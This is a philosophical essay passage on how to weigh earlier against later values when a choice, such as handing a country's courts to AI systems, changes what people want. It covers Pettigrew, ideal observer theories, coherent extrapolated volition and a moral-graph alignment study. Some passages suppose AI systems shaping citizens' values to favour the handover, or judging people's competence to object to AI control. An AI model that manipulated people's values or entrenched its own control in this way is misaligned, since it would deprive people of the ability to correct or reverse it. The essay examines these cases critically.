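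Long reliance on AI might conceivably weaken that general capacity as well. A doctor can assess a patient because the doctor doesn't have the illness. After a handover, every citizen would have been through the same change, so no citizen could assess the others from outside it, and foreigners would have no authority to declare a whole people incompetent. If the AI systems made the assessment, they would be deciding whether people were competent to object to AI control.

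It is also harder for a country to foresee its later situation. The teacher had two previous episodes to go on, and a person planning for dementia can learn from doctors who have treated many patients. The first country to hand over its courts to AI has no such experience to draw on. Its voters could still borrow the Dutch rule that a request must describe the situation it is for. They might write into the handover law that human judges return if wrongful convictions pass a stated rate. Such a clause suits a failure that citizens would recognise whatever their values, but it does not suit a change in the values themselves. Citizens who have come to prefer the AI-run courts can speak for themselves, and they would reasonably ask why a thirty-year-old clause should override their preference.

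NICE's reason for using the public's scores, that the public pays, has no clear equivalent in the invented country either. Most taxpayers don't have the condition they are scoring, so they can pay for a treatment without having been changed by the illness. In the invented country, everyone pays for the courts and lives under them. After year ten, no separate public still holds the earlier values, and people born during the thirty years will pay for a decision they had no vote on. Using the scores of the people who pay would therefore favour the earlier values at the vote and the later ones in year twelve.

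The medical distinction that applies best to an AI handover is between a reversible decision, such as the teacher's two weeks in hospital, and an irreversible one, such as letting a patient die. When doctors are unsure whether to follow Rupina's directive, they can give the antibiotics now and reconsider at the next infection, but they cannot reconsider after letting her die. Voters who keep control can likewise vote again in five years, while those who hand it over may not be able to. This favours waiting without settling whose values are right, although waiting also harms people, such as prisoners whose appeals sit in the backlog. But the teacher's directive is easier to defend than a handover because she recovers, regains her old values and can say whether the doctors did right. Nobody expects the citizens of year twelve to regain their earlier values, so the people who voted will never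 be able to look back and judge the handover by their original values.

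## Can earlier and later values be combined into one judgment?

A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to give Rupina the antibiotics or whether the invented country should hand over control, can follow from a judgment that gives some weight to more than one set of values. Richard Pettigrew makes the most detailed proposal of this kind in *Choosing for Changing Selves*.

### One person as a group of selves

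If a person is a collective of selves, as Pettigrew holds, she can pool their values much as other groups pool their members' views. Climate scientists combine their forecasts of sea level, and electorates combine their rankings of candidates. He proposes that a person should pool her selves' utilities by taking a weighted average, so that the rating of an option a becomes

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)]

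The sum over s and the probabilities P(s | a) work as in the standard formula, but the bracket replaces the single utility function. There are n selves, one for each period of her life, and Uᵢ(a, s) is the utility that self i gives to choosing a and having things turn out as s. The description of s now includes the values she would hold at each time. The weight on self i is αᵢ. The weights lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and may differ from one s to another. If the present self has a weight of 1, the formula reduces to the standard one.

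The probabilities, unlike the utilities, come from the present self alone. Pettigrew explains why by imagining someone who decides on behalf of a group. If the members share values but hold different beliefs, she can listen to everybody, revise her own beliefs and act on them. Nobody can call that unfair, because they were all trying to find the same truth. If the members have different values, and she listens to everybody but then acts on her own values, the others can complain that she ignored theirs. The Warsaw sister who knows more about Britain can therefore influence the younger one's probabilities without her own values counting. On Pettigrew's view, a woman whose later self has different values has to count those values separately.

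### Solutions that Pettigrew rejects

Some economists deny that values change. On their view, someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays wants the same thing all week, which is to enjoy what she eats, so on Monday she should order chocolate for Friday. Pettigrew accepts this for tastes but thinks it fails for Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, and police work would make her value conformity much more. The only thing she wants throughout is to satisfy whatever values she has at the time. On that basis, she should join the police if the job would suit her later values even slightly better than conservation would suit her present ones, however much it changed her. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to have a value if one were happy to swap it for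 any other that was easier to satisfy.

Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to asking which values a person would rather have. A man who enjoys reality television may wish he enjoyed Handel instead, and that wish could decide how he spends his evenings. But such wishes often change along with the preferences they are about. A woman who is happy without children may be happy to be that sort of person, and after adopting a child she may be equally happy to be a devoted mother. Pettigrew also sees no reason to give the wish priority over the preference, since the man could instead stop wishing he enjoyed Handel.

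Another solution treats values as beliefs about what is objectively worthwhile. On this view, a musician who turns to physics has changed her mind about which life is better, and the opinions she expects to hold later are evidence for her, much as other people's opinions are. Pettigrew grants that there are some facts about value, such as that the end of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But this solution requires a fact about exactly how much better it is to direct one's own life than to conform, which he finds implausible. His objection is weaker against simple claims about courts. Convicting innocent people is bad whatever citizens think of it, and voters can say so without knowing how many quick verdicts would make up for losing a human judge.

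### Why take an average?

Groups could also combine rankings instead of scores, as some elections do. Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet three modest conditions at once. The group should prefer one option to another if everyone does, no single member's ranking should always prevail, and the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how members rank those two. Pettigrew's main complaint is that rankings discard how strongly people feel. Suppose three people score option A at 10, 4 and 7 and option B at 1, 5 and 3. Three others score A at 5, 1 and 6 and B at 4, 10 and 4. In both groups, two out of three people prefer A, but A has the higher average in the first group (7 to 3) and B has the higher average in the second (6 to 4).

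His argument for weighted averages starts from the Principle of Minimal Mutilation, his name for the idea that the combined scores should differ as little as possible from each self's scores. Plotting the country's scores on a graph shows how the argument works.

1. Mark each set of values as a point, with the score for keeping control on the horizontal axis and the score for handing over on the vertical. The earlier values are at (60, 40) and the later ones at (30, 80).
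2. Draw a straight line between the two points. Every weighted average of the two sets of values lies on it, and every point on it is a weighted average.
3. Choose a combined judgment that is off the line, such as (60, 80), which gives each option the higher of its two scores. It is 40 units from the earlier values and 30 from the later ones.
4. Find the nearest point on the line, which is (40.8, 65.6). It is 32 units from the earlier values and 18 from the later ones.

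The average is closer to both sets of values, so anyone who wants to stay close to both has no reason to choose (60, 80). Philosophers call this a dominance argument because one choice is better than the other by every self's standard. The same is true of any other point off the line, and the reasoning extends to more options and more selves.

The argument assumes that a combined judgment should aim at closeness, measured in this way, but someone might care more about fairness between selves. It also doesn't show which point on the line is best, because moving towards one set of values means moving away from the other. Even (60, 40), which ignores the later values, passes the test. Pettigrew rejects that extreme because a person whose present self always decided could never break free of her present values unless doing so happened to serve them.

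### The country's average

Let w be the weight on the earlier values and 1 − w the weight on the later ones. Keeping control scores 60w + 30(1 − w), which is 30 + 30w. Handing over scores 40w + 80(1 − w), which is 80 − 40w. The two are equal when 70w = 50, so handing over scores higher whenever w is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

| Weight on earlier values (w) | Keep control | Hand over control | Higher score |
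|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | Keep |
| 0.8 | 54 | 48 | Keep |
| 5/7 | 51.4 | 51.4 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 45 | 60 | Hand over |
| 1/3 | 40 | 66.7 | Hand over |
| 0 | 30 | 80 | Hand over |

The threshold is high because the later citizens prefer the handover by 50 points, while the voters prefer keeping control by only 20. A voter who gave her present values twice as much weight as her later ones would still have to vote for the handover, by 53.3 to 50. Someone who counted every year equally would set w at 1/3, since the earlier values last for ten of the thirty years. The facts about the country are the same in every row of this table, so the decision depends entirely on w.

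### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew holds that rationality requires little more of the weights than that they add up to 1. He also argues that some weights are more reasonable than others, and that a self should generally count for more if it is more closely connected to the present one. The connections he means are the psychological ones in Parfit's account, which include having similar values. Susanne Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains that giving close selves extra weight guards against alienation and stops people from abandoning their values as soon as others would be easier to satisfy.

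The voters' later selves would get somewhat less weight because they care less about public participation, but they would keep their memories, families and most of their other values. Voters have no unit for measuring the connection between their earlier and later selves, so they cannot calculate whether w should be 0.6 or 0.8, and the decision changes between those two values.

Closeness also depends on who is deciding. At the vote, the earlier values are the present ones and might get a weight of 0.8, which favours keeping control by 54 to 48. In year twelve, the later values are the present ones, and giving them 0.8 favours handing over by 72 to 36. The two judgments are less extreme than they would be if each self ignored the other's values, but they still conflict.

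The philosopher Arif Ahmed raised a related objection to Parfit, that people who discount their distant selves in this way can be exploited. A man who knows that he will care less about charity when he retires might pay £50 today for a binding pledge to give. At retirement he might pay another £50 to get out of it, which would leave him with no pledge and £100 poorer. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable doesn't make someone irrational. That seems right if the man's earlier and later selves have different values. A government can sign a treaty and its successor can pay to leave it without either making a mistake by its own standards.

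How long a change lasts also seems to matter. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes someone who logs on to social media at 1 p.m., intending to stay for five minutes. By 1.05 he wants to stay for half an hour, and at 1.31 he wishes he had logged off. People tend to side with his 1 p.m. preference, perhaps because it soon comes back. They are less inclined to side with the earlier preference of a man who becomes a parent and comes to prefer time with his child to evenings with friends. The country's later values last for at least twenty years, so they are more like the parent's.

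It is harder to decide how much weight to give past selves. Most people think that a man who has lost all interest in poetry owes nothing to the boy who wanted to be a poet. Pettigrew makes an exception if the present self is justly benefiting from a past self's sacrifice. If the voters had paid higher taxes to build up a fund for reopening the human courts, citizens in year twelve who spent it on something else would owe their earlier selves' wishes some weight. If they had not benefited from such a sacrifice, the earlier values could have no weight by then, at least not for being earlier.

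Burri's main criticism concerns Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his future pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but at retirement he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should follow his present values because he is more closely connected to them. Burri invents Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to the portraits now. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better, and says Pettigrew's theory can easily include this reason. But a theory that can include any reason for choosing weights gives limited guidance. If a voter sets w at 0.8 because she cares about elected judges, the number adds no further reason for her vote.

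### People who exist only if the handover happens

If the country keeps control, nobody comes to hold the later values. That option still gets a lower score in the 5/7 calculation, because people with those values would have scored it at 30.

Pettigrew's formula avoids this because, for each possible outcome, it averages over only the selves who would exist in it. Keeping control scores 60 whatever the weights, since everyone in that future holds the earlier values. Handing over still scores 80 − 40w, which exceeds 60 only if w is below 1/2. A voter who set w at 0.6 would support the handover on the first calculation, by 56 to 48, and oppose it on the second, by 60 to 56.

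The second calculation is more sensible, because if the country keeps control, the people who would have regretted that will never exist. But it favors options that produce people who are easy to please. If AI systems shaped citizens until they scored the handover at 100, the handover would win for any w below 2/3, even though nothing else about it had improved. Only a high weight on present values protects the voters from this.

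Krister Bykvist defended a simpler rule in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). He considers a woman who would prefer being single if she were married, and being married if she were single. He argues that how she would feel about a life she never leads is irrelevant to what is prudent for her. She should compare how she would feel about marriage if she were married with how she would feel about single life if she were single. For the country, this means comparing 60 without the handover to 80 with it, or to 66.7 if the handover's first ten years count too. The handover scores higher either way.

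Like Pettigrew's formula, Bykvist's rule disregards the later citizens' 30. But it gives the voters' values no extra weight for being the ones they hold now. A voter using Pettigrew's formula, by contrast, can refuse the handover by setting w above 1/2. Bykvist's rule is about prudence, meaning what is best for the person choosing. So a voter could accept it and still vote for human courts because of an ideal that, like honesty in Bykvist's example, she wants to live up to even if she stops caring about it.

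### Finding a common scale

All these thresholds assume that the earlier and later scores share a scale. Halving both later scores, to 15 and 40, would represent the later values just as accurately but lower the first threshold from 5/7 to 5/9. Many economists have doubted that anyone can compare different people's utilities, and Briggs (2015) argued that the same problem affects different selves of one person. Pettigrew thinks that comparisons between selves are possible and considers several ways to make them.

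The simplest method is to set each self's lowest score to 0 and highest score to 1. If the two courses are the only options, the voters' scores become 1 and 0 and the later citizens' become 0 and 1, so the first threshold is 1/2. But this method, like rankings, treats a mild preference the same as a strong one.

Another way is to use something that both selves value equally as the unit. Suppose a month's pay matters as much to citizens in year twelve as it did at the vote. If the voters would have given up two months' pay to keep control, and the later citizens would give up five to keep the AI systems, the gaps are in the ratio of 20 to 50, as in the original table. Such a unit is easier to find for one person's earlier and later selves than for strangers, because most of a person's wants survive even a large change. The method fails if living under AI systems changes how much people care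 about money.

The 5/7 calculation needs only a shared unit, because adding 20 points to both later scores raises both options equally. The second calculation and Bykvist's rule compare a score on one scale with a score on another, so the scales must also share a zero. In these, adding 20 points to both later scores would help only the handover. Voters would need to know whether the later citizens considered themselves better off than the voters had considered themselves, and a preference between two options cannot show that.

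### How finely to describe the options

Averages can also give different answers depending on how much detail people include. Pettigrew takes this problem from the philosopher Matthias Hild and illustrates it with Maura and Noni, who may go to see a film called *Washington*. Staying at home is worth 0 to each of them. Maura is 75 percent sure that the film is a biography of the president, which she would score at 3, but she would score a political drama at −5. Noni is 75 percent sure that it is a drama, and her scores are the reverse. Each of them rates going at

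0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1

so their average is also 1, and they should go. But if they first average their scores for each kind of film, a biography gets −1 and so does a drama, and they should stay at home.

Pettigrew shows that the same thing can happen to one person whose beliefs and values will change together, such as a parent who gradually learns whether her adopted child is an introvert. He proposes describing the options in enough detail that no further fact would change any self's scores. The voters would then have to list everything about the handover that anyone in year twelve might care about. They can list delays and wrongful convictions, but they may not think of concerns that people acquire only after years under AI-run courts.

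### When the risk is part of the value

Each self needs accurate scores before anyone can average them. A standard method derives the scores from a person's preferences about gambles. Suppose she scores her best outcome at 10 and her worst at 0. If she would be equally happy with a third outcome for certain or a gamble with a 75 percent chance of the best and a 25 percent chance of the worst, the third outcome scores 7.5. Pettigrew uses this method and concedes that willingness to take risks doesn't always match strength of desire, but he thinks it usually works well enough.

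Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, thinks the gamble method fails for some of the experiences at issue. Climbing a mountain without danger would be a different experience, and climbers would not value it the same way. She argues that many transformative choices are similar. A new teacher at a school full of jaded staff risks becoming jaded herself, and if she keeps caring about her pupils, part of her pride comes from having faced that risk. The gamble method values a chance only by its possible outcomes, so it cannot capture this value.

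A voter might value self-government in the same way, and take pride in a sound budget partly because her own representatives could have botched it. Her 60 for keeping control could then be too low. Randell objects to one way of measuring utilities, so averaging might still work with a better one. But the comparison with climbing is imperfect, because climbers mostly risk their own lives, while a voter who welcomes the chance of bad verdicts accepts that risk for the defendants too.

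## Can an idealized observer settle the matter?

Any average of the country's earlier and later scores depends on a weight, and the voters have no agreed way to choose it. The idealized observer, who knows how both courses turn out and judges them without haste or bias, seems to make the weight unnecessary. If she favoured the handover, then on this standpoint it would be good for the country, whatever the voters think now or citizens think in year twelve. Mill's competent judges were a less demanding version of her, since they only had to know the two pleasures they were comparing.

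People appeal to an idealized observer whenever they ask what they would think if they were less angry or had seen all the figures. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy. Doggo is really a robot without feelings. Alfred would stop caring about Doggo's happiness if he knew this, so he seems to be making a mistake now. It is harder to say whether a voter who prefers human judges could be mistaken in the same way.

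### A stranger's judgment, or one's own improved

Roderick Firth gave the classic description of an impartial observer in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). Roughly, he proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it with approval. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them vividly at once. She has no stake in the outcome and no feelings about particular people, such as love or resentment. She is consistent and otherwise a normal human being.

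Peter Railton's judge is an improved version of the person whose good is in question. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, who feels ill and homesick abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines a Lonnie-Plus, with full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and no errors of reasoning. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want, in this case clear fluids. Railton doesn't ask what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself, because his greater knowledge gives him different needs. Lonnie-Plus has no use for a medical handbook, for instance, but he might want Lonnie to read one.

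Firth's observer knows more than the actual person and is impartial, so she would care as much about a prisoner whose appeal is stuck in the backlog as about a voter who enjoys jury service. Railton's improved voter knows more and reasons better than the actual voter, but she keeps her attachments, so she may want human courts partly because her father was a magistrate. The two theories also have different aims, because Firth is defining what is right and Railton is defining what is good for a particular person.

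Firth's requirement that the observer be otherwise normal gives the observer dispositions to react with, but it causes trouble when values change. A normal citizen at the time of the vote cares a good deal about taking part in public decisions, while a normal citizen in year twelve cares less. Richard Brandt objected in the 1950s that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently to the same act. If they did, it would be false that every ideal observer would approve of the act, and also false that every ideal observer would disapprove.

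### Can one mind compare the lives?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asks how the observer could get her information. Descriptions are not enough, because an experience can make people feel the importance of facts they already had clearly in mind. So the observer apparently has to live the lives she compares, or come very close to doing so. But living one life can prevent her from learning what another is like. Sobel mentions a member of an Amish community who knows little of the world outside. Someone who has already lived in a big city can't find out what that life is like for a person who hasn't. Villiger's 2024 survey quotes Sobel on the limits of description and counts him among the forerunners of L. A. Paul.

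She might avoid this problem by living one life at a time, forgetting each before she starts the next, and recovering all her memories at the end. Sobel doubts that this works either. She would still have to compare the recovered memories using the tastes she has at that moment. If those tastes come from the last life she lived, the order of the lives may decide the verdict. If they are new tastes, produced by recovering thousands of incompatible memories, it isn't clear why they deserve any authority.

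Connie Rosati raises a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She argues that what a life is like depends on the personality of the person living it. A shy woman who imagines being a politician while staying shy learns what politics is like for a shy person. To learn what it is like for a bold person, she would have to become bold, and would then lose the perspective from which shyness feels natural. Rosati concludes that no single person could be fully informed about all the lives open to her.

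Even if such a person were possible, she might be too different from the actual person to speak for her. Someone who had absorbed everything about every possible life would have changed enormously, and Rosati asks why anybody should defer to her. Sobel suggests that the idealized self might see the actual person's life much as most of us would see our own life after severe brain damage, and might even think it not worth living. Margo's directive raises a similar problem, because there, too, a more capable self judges a diminished one.

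One reply is that the observer needs much less than full information. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need to have lived every life, only to know that Lonnie is dehydrated. Similarly, the voters have only two options to compare, and someone in year five of a handover has used both kinds of court. This seems a good answer to the objection that full information is impossible, since most decisions don't require it. It works less well for a transformative change, because the observer would also need to know what life is like for someone who already has the new values. The citizen in year five doesn't have those values, and by year twelve she no longer sees the courts as she did at the vote.

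Railton also helps by distinguishing what the improved self wants for herself from what she wants for the actual person. A retired champion can advise a beginner without wanting the beginner to share her physical condition or ambitions. But her advice still reflects some view of what makes a sporting life go well, and another champion might disagree with it.

Rosati answers more directly in later work, arguing that a person's good must be something she would care about under conditions that she herself has reason to care about. A voter might accept the verdict of a self who was calm and had read the evidence but reject that of a self who had lived a thousand lives. This requirement keeps the improved self recognisable, but it also lets the actual person choose the conditions, so voters at the time of the vote and citizens in year twelve may choose different ones.

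### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch's objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005) would stand even if one mind could compare every life. People ask someone with a working watch for the time because her answer depends on what time it is, and they judge the colour of a coat in daylight for a similar reason. Good conditions make a person better at detecting facts that don't depend on her judgment. Anyone who believes that facts about value are independent in this way can treat an idealized observer's judgment as excellent evidence of them.

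On many theories, though, there are no such facts, and something is good because the observer approves of it. Enoch asks why her approval should count for more than anyone else's if there are no facts for her to detect. He suspects that defenders of these theories idealize only to avoid embarrassing results, such as having to say that milk is good for Lonnie because he wants it.

Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information matters even if value depends on what people favour, because people favour things under some understanding of what those things are. Alfred wants a creature with feelings to be happy, but no such creature exists. Someone who wants to live under AI-run courts but has no idea what that would be like doesn't fully have an attitude towards those courts. Better information connects her attitude to the actual courts, without requiring any independent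 fact about which courts are better. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that Enoch's side and its opponents have both overlooked how different the purposes of idealization can be.

Sobel's reply works for information, but most descriptions of an ideal judge include more, usually that she is calm, consistent and free of bias. Calmness helps a voter understand courts only if anger was distorting her picture of them, and an angry voter who has just watched an innocent neighbour go to prison may understand them better than a calm one. A voter therefore has good reason to ask what she would think if she knew the rate of wrongful convictions, but much less reason to defer to a calmer version of herself whose calmness has changed what she cares about.

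### Two observers for one country

When a change is transformative, the improved-self account applies to two people, the voter and the citizen of year twelve. Each can ask what she would favour with full information. The scores below are invented, on the assumption that both learn a good deal. The voter learns that AI-run courts convict fewer innocent people than she feared and that human judges are slower than she thought. The later citizen learns from transcripts of old hearings that judges often explained their decisions to the losing side, and she also learns of some mistakes by the AI systems.

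| Invented scores, 0 to 100 | Keep control | Hand over control |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier values | 60 | 40 |
| Earlier values, fully informed | 58 | 52 |
| Later values | 30 | 80 |
| Later values, fully informed | 36 | 76 |

Information has brought the two people's views closer together, but the voter still favours keeping control and the citizen still favours the handover. If the voter's score for handing over had risen to 59 instead of 52, both would have favoured the handover, and idealizing would have settled the matter. Idealizing is worth doing because some disagreements between earlier and later selves are about facts. But the change in the invented country alters what people want, so knowing the facts may not bring them to agree.

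Averaging the two informed judgments again requires choosing a weight. With weight w on the informed earlier values, keeping control scores 36 + 22w and handing over scores 76 − 24w, so handing over scores higher whenever w is below 40/46, or about 0.87. The threshold on the uninformed scores was about 0.71. The voter's view now needs more weight to prevail because the facts weakened her preference more than they weakened the later citizen's.

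An impartial observer in Firth's style starts from neither row, but she doesn't avoid this problem. She can rank a quick verdict against a hearing before a human judge only if she has a view about how much each matters, and whoever specified her chose that view.

### An observer for all of humanity

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to all of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was looking for a goal to give an extremely powerful AI system. He proposed that the system act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up more closely together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave alone what people would still disagree about.

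Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on a website of explanatory articles, lists three conditions. People would know everything the AI system knows. They would think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments. They would also know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or a greater ability to modify themselves. The system would then do what most existing humans would predictably want in common under these conditions. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips. The proposal is for people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI system such a complicated goal.

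The proposal acts only on agreement, which is a sensible answer to Brandt's worry that ideal observers might differ, but in the invented country it might give no verdict. It also starts from existing humans, who have the earlier values at the vote and the later ones in year twelve, so the same procedure could favour human judges in one year and AI-run courts in the other. The condition that people had grown up together doesn't obviously help. A voter and a later citizen might well agree if they had grown up together under human judges, but they might agree on something else if they had grown up together under AI-run courts. As with any AI forecast about a handover, the voters would also find the answer hard to check, here because they could not think as fast as the system does.

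### Choices that no ideal settles

Yudkowsky's definition extrapolates people's wishes in the way they would want. Carlsmith considers this and other ways of choosing a procedure, and finds that with each of them, the actual person still has to make a choice.

The procedure for idealizing people might be the same for everyone, and the obvious candidate is to give them full information. To picture the result, Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something he can't explain to an ordinary human. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Perhaps galaxy Joe sees something precious that Carlsmith can't,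 or perhaps he has become an alien. If galaxy Joe's attitudes determine what is good for Carlsmith, there is no further fact about which is true.

The order in which people learn things could matter too. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether her ideal self has read it. She may regard the novel as brainwashing before she reads it, but afterward she would think her ideal self has read it. Full information also doesn't determine how a person should resolve conflicts between her values, for example how far to give up a strong intuition for a simpler principle.

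Letting people use whichever procedure for reflection they actually endorse raises two problems. Many people are as unsure about how to reflect as they are about what to value. Someone might also endorse a procedure that fixes her beliefs early and never lets her learn that they are false, and if her endorsement settles the matter, she can't be wrong to choose it.

That suggests asking which procedure her idealized self would endorse, but this is circular. Carlsmith points out that a procedure can easily produce people who approve of it. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may look back on the brainwashing as enlightenment, much as people who took the gladness pill were glad to have taken it.

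Carlsmith still thinks idealizing can identify some mistakes. He doubts that many of his plausible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can treat that as a mistake. Similarly, probably no sensibly idealized version of any voter would favour courts that convicted people at random. Where his idealized selves diverge, Carlsmith regards them as advisers whose advice he may take or refuse, and he thinks that deciding whom to trust is partly deciding who to be. This is a plausible and even attractive position for a single person, but in a country, the people who choose which advisers to trust are also choosing for neighbours who trust different ones.

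### Would reflection converge?

The problem would be much smaller if careful reflection led people from different starting points to similar values. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt this in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. They ask whether most people with power would come to accept the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

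MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that today's wide agreement on the value of health, wealth and freedom may disappear once everybody has plenty of them, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. They also compare moral reflection so far to a short walk. Two people who leave the same spot will be close together after ten metres whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. The spread of liberal values over recent centuries is also weak evidence of convergence, since people brought up with those values would see their spread as progress.

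Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, the truth may be very strange, and people who learned it might not want to act on it. If there are no such facts, people with different starting points and different ways of reflecting have little reason to reach the same views. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total happiness, and still disagree about which experiences count as the best happiness and how to produce them. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such open questions free parameters. If there were ten, and two reflective people had an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing on each, their chance of agreeing on all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

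This argument depends on how much agreement the task requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse are concerned with futures that achieve most of the value they could, which they think is a narrow target. A country voting on its courts needs agreement only on which of two options is better, and people can agree on that for different reasons. So their argument makes it doubtful that reflection would lead people to agree on everything, but it leaves open whether reflection would lead the voters and the later citizens to agree on this one decision.

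They also doubt that people would do what their reflective selves would want. Someone buying a birthday present for his partner might suspect that, after a million years of ethical reflection, he would want to spend the money on strangers. He will probably buy the present anyway. AI advisers could explain the arguments to him, but arguments that would persuade him after that much reflection might not persuade him in an afternoon.

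MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in compromise. If some groups want a familiar kind of good life and others want to maximise total happiness, the first could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they care about. A country could similarly let some provinces keep human judges while others adopt AI-run courts, but it could not divide control over its national budget as easily.

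### Asking people which value is wiser

Nobody can consult an observer with perfect knowledge, but people can say whether someone they hear about has become wiser. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built a procedure on such judgments, meant to give AI systems a set of values that the public would recognise as its own. They count one value as wiser than another in a given situation if a person who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second. The first might clarify what was really important about the second, or balance it with something else that matters.

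They recruited 500 people who were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. The users were a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent who can't get a ten-year-old to do his homework, and someone who wants to know what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The procedure then had four steps.

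1. The language model GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account, often asking about choices in the participant's own life.
2. The model turned the interview into a "values card", a short list of what someone with that value pays attention to. Cards that expressed the same value were merged.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser.
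4. If a majority said yes, an arrow joined the two values for that kind of situation.

The median participant took 15 minutes. The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the leading values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method first developed for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the support for A also counts toward D.

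They wanted to know whether this would bring relevant experience to the top without anyone naming experts in advance. In 60 interviews, participants said that they had had or considered an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the value they expressed most often, in 22 percent of those interviews. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly when ranked by vote count alone. This is encouraging, but it is only one value on one question.

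The arrows were surprisingly consistent for such divisive subjects and formed only one small cycle. The researchers also showed participants their own value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 percent thought its position was fair. An appendix to the paper says that 89 percent preferred the wiser value to their own, but the question doesn't support a claim that strong, because someone can accept that her value was treated fairly and still think it is the better one.

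The stories are the weakest part of the design. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing other participants a story in favor of the reverse change would be a good check. They also caution that the results may not carry over to countries with very different cultures, that the best values for a person may not be the best for a machine, and that the method does not resolve conflicts that are purely about power. At publication they were training a model on a new, larger graph and did not yet know whether users would prefer it.

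One interview in the paper shows how some of the agreement came about. A participant who called abortion murder had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she later changed her mind because she grew in her faith. GPT-4 gave her a card saying that the chatbot should help users keep to their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage people to follow a false religion, and accepted the card only for fellow Christians. The interviewer told her that the card would not guide conversations with everyone, and the card did not include her condition. But the study was about how a chatbot should answer the public, and her condition was a large part of what she believed.

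Her change of mind also resembles the country's. She sees it as growth, but a woman who had changed her mind in the opposite direction might say the same. Klingefjord and colleagues try to separate gains in wisdom from what they call shifts in focus, where a person simply decides that something else matters more. Participants accepted the move from instilling discipline in a child to igniting his curiosity as a gain in wisdom, because both values aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity serves it better. They found no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family life.

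By that test, citizens who stop caring about public participation and start caring about quick verdicts have probably shifted focus. The graph would have no arrow between the two values, so voters could not use it to judge the change. It would be different if the later citizens could explain that they had valued juries mainly as a protection against biased judges, and that AI-run courts protect them better. Voters could ask people in the neighbouring country about this and read the answers themselves instead of relying on a story that an AI system had written.

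## Can one generation judge a change that its descendants will live with?

People in the neighbouring country can describe how their values changed because they remember the old ones, but fewer of them remember each year. Suppose everyone lives to 81 and as many people turn 21 each year as die. Adults then range evenly in age from 21 to 81. Over thirty years, half of them die and are replaced by people who were children or unborn at the start. By the end of the invented country's handover, half of its adults would have had no vote on it.

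The older sister who moved to Britain can compare the two countries because she has lived in both. When a change lasts for generations, eventually nobody alive has known both conditions. The sister also chose to move, whereas the twenty-five-year-old citizen in the last year of the handover never agreed to it. Unlike her grandmother, she has only ever held the later values, so she can't remember holding others or find them in her own old letters.

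No child consents to her first values, though. Children who grow up under human judges learn to respect juries before they are old enough to object, so the lack of consent counts against both keeping control and handing it over. The two choices differ in what the granddaughter can do once she grows up. She could campaign for AI-run courts if the country had kept control, but she might have no way to get human judges back if it had handed control over.

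### Descendants who owe their lives to the vote

Even if the handover went badly, the granddaughter might have to say that it had not made her worse off. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit starts from the claim that if a person had not been conceived when she was, she would never have existed, and any child conceived at another moment would have been someone else. The consequences for the country follow in four steps.

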